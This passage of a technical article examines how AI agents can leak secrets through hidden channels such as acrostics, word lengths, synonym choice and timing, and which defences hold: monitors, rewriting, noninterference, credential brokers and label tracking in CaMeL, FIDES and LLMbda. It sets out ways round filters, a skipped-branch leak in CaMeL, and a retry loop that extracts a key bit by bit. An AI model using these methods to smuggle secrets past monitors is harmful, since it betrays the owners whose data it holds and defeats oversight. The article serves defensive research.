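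Metere tested the monitor with 20 trials for each carrier and setting, and measured the mutual information between the bits his programs hid and the bits a decoder recovered. Under full enforcement every step acts, but by default only the harmless clean-up and a check for recognisable credentials can change or block a message, and most other steps just record what they would have done.

| Carrier | Capacity removed by default | Capacity removed under full enforcement |
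|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters (three kinds), lookalike letters, order of data fields | 100% | 100% |
| Number of spaces, repeated punctuation, choice of synonyms, base64 blocks | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages | not reported | 100% |
| Mean given by Metere | 60.2% | 100% |

By default, the defence fully blocks some of the carriers with published figures and doesn't block the others at all. An attacker who knows the defence will choose an unblocked carrier, so the mean of 60.2% is not a useful guide to the danger. The default setting did flag every trial, so an owner who reads the log would at least learn of the attempt.

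The 100% figure applies to encoders that Metere built himself, for carriers his steps were designed to remove. He also works for Enclawed, whose product contains the monitor. Running more than 20 trials of the same encoders would probably add little, since most of the steps do the same thing every time. Encoders written by someone trying to beat the monitor would be much more informative, and Metere invites others to add them.

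He didn't test acrostics, rhymes or word lengths. The synonym rules change a word only if it belongs to one of their groups and isn't already that group's standard word. An attacker who knows the groups can therefore ask for standard words, which still differ in length and first letter. The ledger probably wouldn't help either, because a short poem in plain English contains nothing that resembles a block of encoded data.

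Rephrasing by a model should disrupt word lengths and first letters much more thoroughly. Metere did not measure it because its output varies and it needs a live model, so its strength against any carrier has been argued but not measured.

### What rewriting cannot remove

Suppose an agent can express the same content in k different ways, and a rewriter replaces all of them with one standard version. Let M be the content, which the rewriter keeps, and V the choice among the k versions, which it discards. The original text T is the combination of the two, so the information it carries about the secret S divides into two parts:

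I(S;T) = I(S;M) + I(S;V|M)

The second part can't exceed log₂ k bits, because V has only k possible values. The rewriter removes that part and doesn't change I(S;M). As long as the rewriter doesn't depend on the secret, it can't add leakage.

For example, a guest asks where to have breakfast, and the agent can recommend any of 16 cafés in any of eight wordings, so its reply can carry 7 bits. A rewriter that always uses the same wording removes 3 bits, but it can't change the café without changing the advice, so the other 4 bits remain. That is more than enough for one decimal digit, and four such replies are enough for the door code.

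Stronger rewriting moves more of the text from M to V, as these steps show:

| Step | What it removes | What can still depend on the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Sort every list alphabetically | The order of the items | Which items are on the list |
| Use one word from each group of synonyms | The choice among synonyms | The lengths and first letters of the words that remain |
| Rephrase every sentence | Most word lengths, first letters and rhymes | The order of the sentences, the facts, the subject |
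| Write a new text from a bare list of facts | The wording and the order | Which facts the agent included |

Sorting a list of ten sights removes the 21.8 bits that their order could carry. But if the agent picked those ten from 20 in the area, the selection can still carry 17.5 bits, which is more than the door code contains.

Experimental results match the derivation. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes a test in which messages were hidden in summaries of people's finances and jobs, and a model then paraphrased the summaries. Messages hidden in the meaning were bound to survive, since a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. Prompting the model to paraphrase more aggressively disrupted more of the hidden messages but also made the summaries longer and vaguer. The new wording blurred bad signs such as high expenses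 and negative cash flow, so a model that made decisions from the summaries accepted people too readily.

The leak would probably also survive paraphrasing in the stories that Holtzman and West collected, since those stories revealed the secret through their subject and setting. A story about a keeper who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens suggests a lighthouse however it is worded.

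Hopper and colleagues also proved that a hidden message can survive rewriting if the warden may change each letter only within limits, although they think their general method is impractical. A warden who may replace every letter with a new one, drawn independently from the ordinary distribution, destroys the message. The guesthouse could do this by discarding the agent's poem and having a model that has never seen the code write another. This works for a poem about the sea, but it would be useless for a reply that depends on information only the agent has.

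### The value of defences without a proof

A defender could reply that few attackers are cryptographers, and that a defence can be worth having even if someone can beat it. Pfister and colleagues provide some evidence for this by simulating a rule that ends a session after three flagged messages. The rule would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past the string check, the judge and the long instruction, because most attackers had messages flagged before they succeeded. It would also lock out some honest users, especially those whose questions resemble attacks.

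The benefit depends on how quickly the secret can leak. Suppose a detector has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. A stranger with unlimited attempts will probably succeed within seven. If the agent stops replying after three alarms, the chance of success falls to 27%. That is still high for the guesthouse, because one undetected poem reveals the whole code.

If each undetected reply carries only one bit, the stranger needs 14 of them to learn the code. Each email address yields a third of a bit on average before the agent stops replying to it, so the stranger would need about 42 addresses. Using that many would be inconvenient and easy for the owner to notice. This estimate is optimistic for the owner, because a stranger who finds a request that the detector misses can keep reusing it.

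Alarms also let the owner respond. For example, an owner who sees a flagged request for a poem about the door code can change the code right away, even if an earlier poem got through.

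## Noninterference: when an output reveals nothing about the secret

Noninterference requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on the secret. If an agent meets this requirement, its replies reveal nothing about the secret through any carrier. Filters, judges and rewriters, by contrast, deal with particular carriers, so a stranger who finds one blocked can look for another.

### The 1982 definition and a version for random systems

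Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982. They modelled a computer as a machine whose state changes when users issue commands, and each user sees an output that depends on that state. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Noninterference*, explain that one group of users doesn't interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would never change what the other group sees. At the guesthouse, the stranger's screen would have to show the same thing it would have shown if the owner had never used the machine.

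The slides also note an assumption that the machine holds no sensitive information at the start, so secrets enter only through commands. An agent whose initial instructions contain the door code breaks this assumption. It could recite the code to everybody and still pass, because deleting the owner's later commands would not change its output. A better test for an agent is therefore to swap the secret for a different one and see whether the output changes.

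The 1982 definition also assumes a deterministic machine. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same message differently even when the code stays the same. Gray (1992) extended noninterference to random systems, where the comparison is between probabilities. For an agent, the requirement is that for every attacker input a, every pair of secrets s and s′, and every observable output o,

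P(o | a, s) = P(o | a, s′)

with the rest of the context held fixed. The output o includes everything the attacker can observe: replies, refusals, requests to a website the attacker runs, and the time of each if the attacker has a clock. In a longer conversation, a is the attacker's whole strategy, meaning a rule that picks each message on the basis of the earlier replies.

*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) states nearly the same condition for agents that use tools. It compares the raw bytes that leave the system, so it needs no separate rule for encoded or paraphrased secrets. It also lets the two distributions differ slightly, by at most δ in the probability of any event. If δ is 0.01, an attacker choosing between two equally likely codes will be right at most 50.5% of the time after one reply. After 100 replies, each with that allowance, the limit is about 82%. The paper uses the condition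 as a standard for comparison and doesn't claim that its own defence meets it.

An output can leak information about a secret even when the same outputs are *possible* for every secret. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so both 0 and 1 are always possible. But if the system picks each of the three options a third of the time, its output matches the secret two times in three, which leaks about 0.08 bits. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar in tests by Fairoze and colleagues. It still produced the number it was protecting, but less often than chance.

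### Two runs that differ only in the code

Two hypothetical copies of the guesthouse agent are identical except for their codes, 4713 and 5713. The stranger sends both the same message.

| What the stranger asks for | Reply if the code is 4713 | Reply if the code is 5713 |
|---|---|---|
| The check-out time | "By eleven, please." | "By eleven, please." |
| A sentence whose word lengths follow the code | "They spotted a fox." | "Alice spotted a fox." |
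| Whether the code is 4713 | "I can't discuss that." | "No, it isn't." |

The agent passes the test for the check-out time but fails it for the other two. Noninterference requires the agent to pass for every message that anyone could send.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) likewise gives a concrete test for a leak, which is whether two values of the secret can produce different observations when the attacker's input is the same. In one of its examples, whether the secret leaks depends on what the attacker can observe. A user called Alice must approve the exact text of each reply, and each approval permits one message. The attacker's email makes her agent try to send her private data before it sends the approved reply. A monitor blocks the attempt unless the data is identical to the approved text, in which case the message goes out and uses up the approval. The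 attacker receives one message with the same text either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the data matched, so an attacker with a clock learns whether it did.

Two runs can also differ without leaking anything. Suppose the agent adds a random digit to each digit of the code, keeps only the last digit of each sum, and sends the result. If the random digits are 9, 5, 2 and 2, the code 4713 becomes 3235 and 5713 becomes 4235. Every four-digit result is equally likely whatever the code is, so someone who doesn't know the random digits learns nothing about the code. Perfectly secure ciphers work this way, and Clarkson and Schneider express their security in the same form as noninterference.

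The switch that Millen analysed also reveals nothing about its sender when other users' commands are equally likely to reverse its position or leave it unchanged. It still fails the 1982 definition, because deleting the sender's commands would change the position. That definition is deliberately pessimistic because the attacker might know or control what the other users do.

### Why no code can get through

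Suppose an agent satisfies the equation, and fix any attacker input a. Each output o then has a probability q(o) that is the same for every secret. The probability that the secret is s and the output is o is therefore

P(s, o) = P(s) × q(o)

The secret and the output are independent, so P(s, o) = P(s)q(o). Dividing by q(o) gives P(s | o) = P(s), so an attacker who has read the output considers each secret as likely as before. The remaining entropy H(S|O) equals the initial entropy H(S), so the mutual information I(S;O) = H(S) − H(S|O) is zero. The attacker's best guess is also no more likely to be right than before, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

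This proof doesn't refer to letters, words or lengths. Any decoding method, including one that nobody has invented yet, has only the output to work from, so its guess is also independent of the secret, however much computing power it uses.

Millen proved the corresponding theorem for the 1982 definition in 1987, assuming that the secret user's inputs were independent of everyone else's. A similar assumption is necessary for agents. Suppose the owner's door code is 1968, their birth year, and the agent tells guests about the owner's 58th birthday party this year. Changing the code in the agent's context wouldn't change what it says about the party, so the agent satisfies noninterference. But a guest who knows that people often use their birth year as a code could work out the year from the owner's age and guess the code.

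An agent that satisfies noninterference cannot fulfill the stranger's word-length request. Let V(s) again be the set of texts that meet a request when the secret is s. If the agent always answers correctly and writes each text with the same probability for every secret, every text it writes must belong to V(s) for all secrets. Each four-word sentence fits only one code, so no such text exists.

A few secret-dependent requests are harmless by this test. If the stranger asks for a line that contains the last digit of the code, "0123456789" is a correct answer for every code, and an agent that always gives it leaks nothing.

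The same argument limits how often a confined agent could succeed by luck. The sets V(s) for the 10,000 codes don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the average probability of a correct answer is at most 1 in 10,000. An agent that gets the sentence right even 1% of the time therefore violates noninterference. An agent that refuses most such requests, or miscounts letters in most of its replies, still violates it if it succeeds more often than an agent that has never seen the code could.

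### Why reading a reply cannot settle the question

"They spotted a fox." might come from an agent that sends everyone the same sentence, or from one that is encoding the secret code 4713. The owner can't tell which from the sentence alone, because that depends on what the agent would have written if the code had been different.

Clarkson and Schneider make this precise with traces, which are records of single runs. Some rules can be checked one trace at a time. A monitor can enforce "never write to the network after reading a file", for example, by watching a single run and stopping it at the first forbidden write. Under noninterference, whether a trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce. Noninterference is therefore a property of sets of traces, which Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty. A filter that examines replies one by one cannot determine whether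 an agent satisfies noninterference, but it can make the agent satisfy it, for instance by replacing every reply with the same sentence.

Removing some of a system's behaviours can make it violate a hyperproperty it used to satisfy. This can't happen with a rule such as never writing to the network after reading a file, because a program that never does so still won't when it has fewer behaviours. But the system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit meets the weak requirement that its possible outputs not depend on the secret, and if the first two options are removed, it always outputs the secret. An owner who has a proof that one version of an agent meets such a requirement therefore can't assume that the proof applies to a more restricted version.

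For a deterministic program, two runs are enough to demonstrate a leak. Programmers can also use this fact to prove that there is no leak, through a method called self-composition. They join two copies of the program into one, give the copies different secrets and the same public inputs, and prove that the two outputs always match. This is an ordinary property of a single program, so they can use established methods to prove it.

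An agent is harder to test because its replies are random. As the example with the random digits shows, two different replies don't demonstrate a leak, so a tester has to compare how often each reply occurs. A large enough difference in frequencies can refute noninterference for practical purposes, but finding no difference is much weaker evidence that noninterference holds. If an agent leaks in 0.3% of its replies to a message, a tester who sends that message 1,000 times still has about a 5% chance of never seeing a leak, while an attacker who sends it 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one.

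Those 1,000 trials also cover only one message. Testing every secret is easier, at least for a door code, because comparing one reference code with each of the other 9,999 covers every pair. But nobody can test every message, and a tampered model might leak only after a phrase that its maker chose.

A proof would have to cover all the messages. If the code is in the model's context, that means showing that the code never changes the probability of any token the attacker could notice. Such a proof seems unlikely because the model computes each token from its whole context, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes.

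### Following a secret through a program and through a model

In ordinary software, one can often follow a secret from line to line. Suppose a variable called `reply` starts out as "Goodbye." and a program then runs these two lines:

```
draft = code
if code > 5000: reply = "See you soon."
```

The first line copies the code into `draft`, which is an explicit flow. The second line is an implicit flow, because anyone who reads the reply can tell whether the code is above 5000, even though the line never copies a digit into `reply`.

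Implicit flows are easy to miss because a program can leak a secret by skipping a line. If the code is 4713, the second line does nothing and the stranger receives "Goodbye.", which reveals that the code is at most 5000. A monitor that marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it would leave this reply unmarked. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found such a gap in CaMeL. In their example, a skipped assignment lets through an email that shows whether a customer's balance is above a threshold. They proved a form of noninterference for their own programming language that ignores what an attacker can learn from whether a program finishes.

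An acrostic resembles the second line of the program. When the secret was FERN, the agent began its verse with "Fog" rather than "Mist" because it needed an F. The secret determined which of many harmless options the agent used, just as the code determined the reply. But a model has no `if` statement that an analyst could point to. It makes the choice through arithmetic on billions of numbers, and the secret can affect any of the intermediate results.

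The word "Fog" looks the same whether the model chose it for its first letter or because the verse is about the sea. Software outside the model therefore can't identify which words in the verse depend on the secret. It has to treat the whole reply as depending on everything the model has read, or make sure that the model never reads the secret.

### Giving the model a name instead of the secret

Noninterference holds if the model never receives the secret and the software around it keeps the secret from affecting anything the attacker sees. The output then depends only on the attacker's input, the rest of the context and random choices, none of which change when the secret does. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds for any model, including one that an attacker has tampered with.

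The guesthouse owner can do this with the door code by replacing 4713 with DOOR_CODE in the agent's instructions. When the agent writes to a guest, the mail program looks up the address in the bookings and inserts the real code only if that guest arrives today. A stranger who asks for a poem that follows the code can get, at most, a poem based on the letters in DOOR_CODE.

Access keys for online services need a little more machinery, because the agent has to use them. A credential broker is a program outside the model that holds the keys and adds them to requests. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, and Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe systems of this kind. Combining their designs, a request to a booking site would go as follows:

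1. The owner stores the key in the broker, along with the address of the booking site. The model sees only a name for the connection, such as "bookings".
2. The model writes a request that uses this name, for example to move a guest's arrival to Friday.
3. Ordinary software adds the identity of the user and the session, puts the request into a fixed format, and checks it against the owner's rules. For a risky action, it can also ask the owner to confirm.
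4. If the request passes, the software issues an approval that contains a checksum of the whole request. Computing this checksum takes a cryptographic key that the model doesn't have.
5. The executor, the only program that can contact the site, computes the checksum again and makes sure that the approval is recent and unused. If the model has changed Friday to Saturday in the meantime, the checksums differ and the executor refuses.
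6. The executor adds the access key, sends the request to the stored address, and passes the site's answer back to the model.

Ma and Schmid use references for documents as well as for keys. In their example, an agent must forward an invoice to the person who approves payments. The model receives a reference, INV_42, and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date. It can plan with the summary and put the reference in an email, but only the executor can exchange the reference for the invoice.

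In a real system, the reference is a long, unpredictable string unrelated to the content. This matters for short secrets. If the reference to a door code were an ordinary hash (a fixed scrambling of the value), an attacker could hash all 10,000 possible codes and see which one matched.

### Brokers in use

Many agents still hold their keys directly. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, reports that many development frameworks guide programmers to store keys unencrypted in environment variables, settings that a running program can read. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) says such keys are usually also broad in scope and easy to copy elsewhere, and proposes keeping them in hardware.

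*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes the change to a broker in a healthcare setting. An audit had found keys in start-up scripts, workspace files, and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. In the new design, each agent sends its requests without a key to a small program running beside it, which adds the key and forwards them. The program also limits how many requests the agent can make, where they can go and how large they can be. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype that extends the idea to remote logins, where the broker carries out the agent's commands itself.

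Kenney and colleagues at the software company Corvic AI tested the company's own broker in September 2026. They ran code where an agent's code would run and looked for the keys from there. Code that contained no key made a successful request to GitHub, which shows that the broker had added one. The key did not appear in any of the 20 environment variables, in the usual files, or in the request as it was visible to the code.

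They also sent requests to three echo services, which send back whatever they receive. None of the echoes contained a key, so the broker had not attached one to requests for the wrong address. All 16 checks gave the expected result. A connection to an economic data service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, but this exposed nothing. The 16 checks, which the vendor apparently ran once each, are more a sanity check than a security evaluation. They leave out redirects, for example, which could send a request from an approved address to another one.

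### Echoes, borrowed authority and data the model must read

The echo services in that test were not the keys' intended destinations. A harder case is an approved service that repeats the key. Its error message might quote the failed request in full, or a settings page might display the key to whoever is logged in. When that response returns to the model, the key enters the context, and any carrier can again be used to leak it. Kenney and colleagues list leaks through errors as a remaining threat and did not test a compromised destination.

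The broker could search each answer for the key before passing it on. This should work better than searching an agent's replies, because an honest service isn't trying to disguise anything. But one common login method sends the user name and password in base64, so a search for the plain password would miss it if the service echoed the request. It is safer for the broker to pass on only the fields the task needs, such as the new arrival date.

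The model might also produce the echo itself. If the executor replaced a reference with its value wherever it appeared, an injected instruction could have the agent mail the key's reference to a stranger, and the executor would fill in the key. Ma and Schmid therefore store with each reference a list of destinations the executor may send the value to. The executor also must not answer yes-or-no questions about the value, because enough answers could together reveal it.

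Even a careful broker can leak information about a key. In the GitHub test, the service's answer identified the account the key belonged to. An attacker who could read that answer would learn whose key it was, but nothing about its characters.

A larger problem is that the attacker may not need the secret. Suppose the guesthouse has an electronic lock, and the agent can ask a broker to open it. A stranger who persuades the agent to do this gets in without learning the code. Noninterference still holds for the code, because the door would have opened whatever the code was.

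Kenney and colleagues scored several threats out of 25 by likelihood and impact. They judged that a broker lowers the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. A broker still limits the damage. An attacker who has copied a key can use it from anywhere until the owner cancels it, but one who only controls the agent has to go through the broker's checks each time.

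Those checks have to cover the whole action. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but her approval permits the agent's next message whatever it contains. An injected instruction makes the agent send her private data first, and the monitor then blocks the reply she had approved. Tying the approval to the exact request prevents this, although the owner can still approve a harmful request by mistake.

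References don't help when the model has to read the private data to do its job. An agent can forward an invoice without seeing it, but it can't summarise a letter or answer a question about a contract that way. As a compromise, Ma and Schmid use summaries that software produces by fixed rules, without a language model. The software keeps up to eight fields or items per container, cuts each text field at 512 characters, and replaces details such as account numbers with placeholders. But 512 characters can hold a lot of private information, and anything in the summary can leak. Ma and Schmid's theorem that the model can't reach protected values therefore covers only references without summaries.

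In tests with GPT-4o-mini, an old model, an attacker tried to extract private data. Leaks occurred in 94% of cases without a defence and in 3% with SecureClaw. On separate office tasks with no attacker, the agent completed 61% with SecureClaw, down from 70% without it.

Some tasks require the agent to tell strangers about the private data. Dongol describes a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests from anyone. Its replies depend on the calendar, so it violates noninterference even though it does what its owner wants. Dongol's criterion is instead whether an injected instruction can reveal anything that an honest request could not.

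The guesthouse has the same difficulty with its bookings. The owner can hide the door code behind a placeholder, but a stranger who asks for a room on Friday has to be told whether one is free. If the stranger asks for every room and the agent says yes, the stranger also learns that the house would otherwise be empty that night. An agent that satisfied noninterference for the booking calendar couldn't answer either request.

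## Agents that track where information came from

An agent must read private data to answer questions about it, so replacing the data with a placeholder doesn't work for those questions. The owner can still control where the agent's text goes. Label tracking attaches a label to each piece of data and copies it to everything computed from that data. Before any text leaves, ordinary software compares its label with the recipient, regardless of how the text is worded.

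### One mailbox and one stranger

Suppose a stranger emails the guesthouse to ask whether it takes dogs, and also wants a short verse about the sea. The owner's mailbox contains an old exchange with a guest about dogs. It also contains an email that tells the cleaner the alarm word, FERN. An agent with label tracking might handle the request like this:

1. The stranger's message arrives with a label listing the people who may read it, namely the owner and the stranger.
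2. The agent searches the mailbox. The exchange about dogs has a label that lists the owner and the old guest, and the email about the alarm lists the owner and the cleaner.
3. All three texts are now in the model's context. The context's label lists only the people who may read every one of them, which leaves the owner.
4. The model writes a reply, and the software gives the whole reply the context's label.
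5. The mail tool looks for the stranger on that label, doesn't find them, and refuses to send the reply.

The verse might begin "Fog is lifting off the bay" and spell FERN down its left side. A text filter could miss that, but the label check blocks the verse, and would also block it if the word were hidden in the rhymes, the word lengths or a code nobody has thought of yet. Paraphrasing the verse doesn't help the stranger either, because the paraphrase carries the same label.

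The check would also refuse "Yes, we take dogs" and a verse with nothing hidden in it, because once the model has read the mailbox, everything it writes may go only to the owner. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent holds one person's private records and handles requests from somebody else. When the researchers blocked all its messages to recipients the owner hadn't approved, the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. The owners in that test ignored every request for approval, so the agent would complete more tasks with a more attentive owner.

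### Separating the planner from the mail

Much of this loss comes from putting everything into one context. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent into two models. A planning model receives the owner's instructions and decides which tools to call, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads that text and returns a value. Software stores the value under a name, so the planning model can order "send `answer` to the stranger" without seeing what `answer` contains.

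Willison wanted to keep injected instructions away from the model that acts. Combined with labels, the split also allows the agent to send some replies. One quarantined call can receive only the stranger's message and write the verse. The verse's label allows the stranger to read it, so the mail tool will send it. If the stranger had asked for initials that spell the alarm word, this call couldn't have complied, because the word isn't in its context. A separate call reads the exchange about dogs and returns "yes". That answer has a label that excludes the stranger, so the mail tool won't send it to them unless the owner deliberately releases it.

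CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, build this split into the agent and add labels to it. In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, the planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python before the agent reads any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy about these records. The interpreter also accounts for the conditions that led to each step. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and Debenedetti and colleagues call formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

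*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system. Its planner works step by step and sees some tool results along the way. If a result would make the planner's label more restrictive, the software hides that result in a variable. For example, the planner might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of the body. It can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, or open the variable and accept the stricter label. A policy can make exceptions for answers that have only a few possible values.

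Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of tool calls, changing the secret doesn't change the data those calls expose to outsiders. But the secret may affect which sequence the agent chooses, and the property doesn't cover what an outsider learns from that choice. Suppose an agent opens a private email and then sends a stranger either the family brochure or the business brochure. Both pass a check on what the agent sends because they are public, but the choice can reveal something about the email. The attack by Liang and colleagues, which inferred an agent's topic from the links it opened, also relied on choices between harmless actions.

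Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, which would cover such choices, but rejected it as too restrictive. In their setting, it would come close to forbidding any tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that might read secrets. The guesthouse owner would again have an agent that can read the mailbox but can't write to anyone.

### Conversations with labels

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that also covers choices and still lets agents write and run their own code. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language based on the lambda calculus, which is a minimal language of functions that theorists use for proofs. An agent is a program in LLMbda.

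In the simplest version, a label marks a value as secret, untrusted, both or neither. The conversation with the model also has a label, which combines the labels of everything the program has sent to the model. The interpreter turns each of the model's replies into a value or a piece of code, and runs that code under the conversation's label. If the model has read a secret, its code can therefore produce only results labeled secret, whatever the code does.

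A single secret would mark a conversation permanently if its label could never be reset, so the language offers two operations, `clear` and `fork`. `clear` empties the conversation and normally resets its label. `fork` makes a temporary copy, runs some steps in it and discards the copy, keeping only the result and its label. A program can create a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and asking a question there. CaMeL and FIDES build this arrangement into their architecture, whereas an LLMbda programmer can decide where to use it.

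At the guesthouse, the main conversation could hold only the owner's request to answer the enquiry. The program forks it, clears the copy, loads the mailbox into it and asks whether the house takes dogs. The answer "yes" comes back marked secret. The main conversation is still public, so the program can keep using it to write text that the stranger will see.

The language also has to track when the program's actions depend on a secret. It does this with a program-counter label, which combines the labels of all the conditions that led to the current step. If `code` is secret, even a constant such as "hello" counts as secret inside `if code > 5000`.

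Conversations need an additional rule. The following program, adapted from an example by Garby and colleagues, would otherwise leak:

```
tell the model "x is false"
if code > 5000: tell the model "x is true"
ask the model for x
```

If the code is 4713, the second line does nothing and the model answers "false". If the code is 5713, the second line would change the conversation. LLMbda stops the program there, as it does whenever a program would write to a public conversation under a condition that depends on a secret. Marking the conversation as secret when it changes wouldn't be enough. With 4713 it would stay unchanged and public, so the answer "false" would tell the reader that the code is at most 5000.

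Stopping the program also leaks information. It finishes if the code is 4713 and stops if it is 5713, so anyone who can tell which happened learns the same bit. The main theorem about LLMbda allows this leak but limits its size.

### The theorem and its leakage bound

The theorem establishes termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Termination-insensitive" means the secret can affect whether the program finishes but cannot otherwise affect what an outsider sees.

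To state this exactly, run one program with two different secrets. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the program finishes with the visible outcome q. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the program never finishes. Garby and colleagues require that a single distribution, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both μ and ν everywhere. An equivalent condition is

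Σ max(μ(q), ν(q)) ≤ 1

If the program always finishes, both sets add up to 1, so the condition holds only if they are identical, which is ordinary probabilistic noninterference. If the model isn't random, the condition requires any two runs that finish to look the same.

Garby and colleagues tried and rejected a simpler definition that compares only the runs that finish. Suppose a program picks A or B by a coin toss, but never finishes if it picks B and the secret is 1. Among finished runs, A then appears every time if the secret is 1 and half the time otherwise. Under the simpler definition, this would count as a forbidden leak, even though the secret has affected only whether the program finishes.

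The theorem leads to a bound on the leak. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the program fails to finish with each secret. The statistical distance between the visible outcomes is half the sum of the differences in their probabilities, and it satisfies

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2

If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one code and 4% with the other, the distance is at most (0.02 + 0.04)/2 = 0.03. The invented program below reaches this limit.

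| What the stranger receives | Code 4713 | Code 5713 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Welcome!" | 98% | 94% | 4 points |
| "Good morning!" | 0% | 2% | 2 points |
| Nothing, because the program did not finish | 2% | 4% | not counted |

The larger probabilities in the first two rows are 98% and 2%, which add up to exactly 1, so the theorem permits this program. Half the sum of 4 points and 2 points is 3 points, or 0.03.

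A stranger can also learn from getting no output. Including the last row raises the distance to 0.04, so someone deciding between two equally likely codes would be right at most 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that nearly always finishes therefore reveals very little in one run. But a program that always finishes for one code and never for the other reveals a full bit, and the theorem allows that too.

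The proof compares the real program with an imaginary version that skips any step as soon as its label becomes too secret for the observer, and uses a dummy value instead. This version never uses either secret, so it behaves identically for both. It also produces each visible outcome at least as often as the real program, since skipping a step can't make a program get stuck. It therefore supplies the single distribution that the definition requires.

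Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes while the agent is running, and it holds even if the model is dishonest. The interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and a further theorem links its behaviour to the definitions in the proof. An agent builder therefore doesn't have to translate the verified design into ordinary code, which could introduce errors.

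A companion theorem covers programs that relabel untrusted data as trusted, as some tasks require. Relabelling weakens the protection against bad instructions, but it cannot cause secrets to leak, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted data.

### Two ways a secret got past CaMeL's monitor

Garby and colleagues use CaMeL to show how easily tracking can miss something. They think the problem is that tracking rarely covers every part of a system, and that a guarantee holds only for the parts it covers. They don't attribute the gap to carelessness by CaMeL's builders.

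One leak is the skipped assignment mentioned earlier, on a branch that the program doesn't take. CaMeL blocks an email inside `if code > 5000`, but the program can change a variable there instead. This version of their example uses the door code:

```
high = True
skipped = True
if code > 5000: skipped = False
if skipped: high = False
if high: send_email(stranger, "Hello")
```

| Line | If the code is 5713 | If the code is 4713 |
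|---|---|---|
| `if code > 5000` | `skipped` becomes False and secret | Nothing happens, so `skipped` stays True and public |
| `if skipped` | Nothing happens, so `high` stays True and public | `high` becomes False and stays public |
| `if high` | The email goes out | No email goes out |

The email is sent only if the code is above 5000, but `high` is public in both cases and the monitor does not flag a leak. J. S. Fenton described this kind of trick in 1974. In LLMbda, a program can overwrite only the conversation, and the rule that blocks writes under a secret condition prevents this leak.

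The other leak is outside the monitor. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries when a program fails, and nothing tracks information in that loop. Whether the monitor blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. That result reaches the loop, but the next attempt still starts with clean labels.

Leaking one bit this way would matter little, but a loop can leak many. Suppose the loop is used to extract the 16-character key, which fits into 96 bits. The program for the first attempt tries to send an email if the first bit of the key is 1. The monitor correctly blocks an email that depends on the key, so a blocked attempt means 1 and an unblocked attempt means 0. The second attempt tests the second bit, and after 96 attempts the loop has a list of all the bits in the key. The list has no label, so a later program could email it. The door code would take 14 attempts.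 The trick with the untaken branch also leaks more bits if the program runs repeatedly with different thresholds.

An attacker would still need some influence over the programs. CaMeL's planner doesn't read the stranger's email, so an ordinary injection probably couldn't make it write either of these, though a planner that somebody had tampered with could. Error messages from a failed attempt might also carry an attacker's words back to the planner. CaMeL censors the messages to prevent this, but Garby and colleagues point out that the censoring comes with no formal guarantee. It also can't hide the fact that an attempt failed.

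Randori, the agent Garby and colleagues built, does its retrying before the program runs on real data. The model writes a program, tests it on mock data, and revises it when there are errors. During these tests, tools such as the one that sends money do nothing. The model then writes a final version, which runs once on the real data. Failures during testing can't reveal the owner's secrets if the mock data doesn't contain them.

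### What the checks cost

AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with instructions injected into the data. Garby and colleagues ran Randori and CaMeL on its 16 banking tasks, three times each. Costa and colleagues had earlier tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on the same tasks with an older model, GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

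| Agent and model | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | always on | 75.0% |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | always on | 64.6% |

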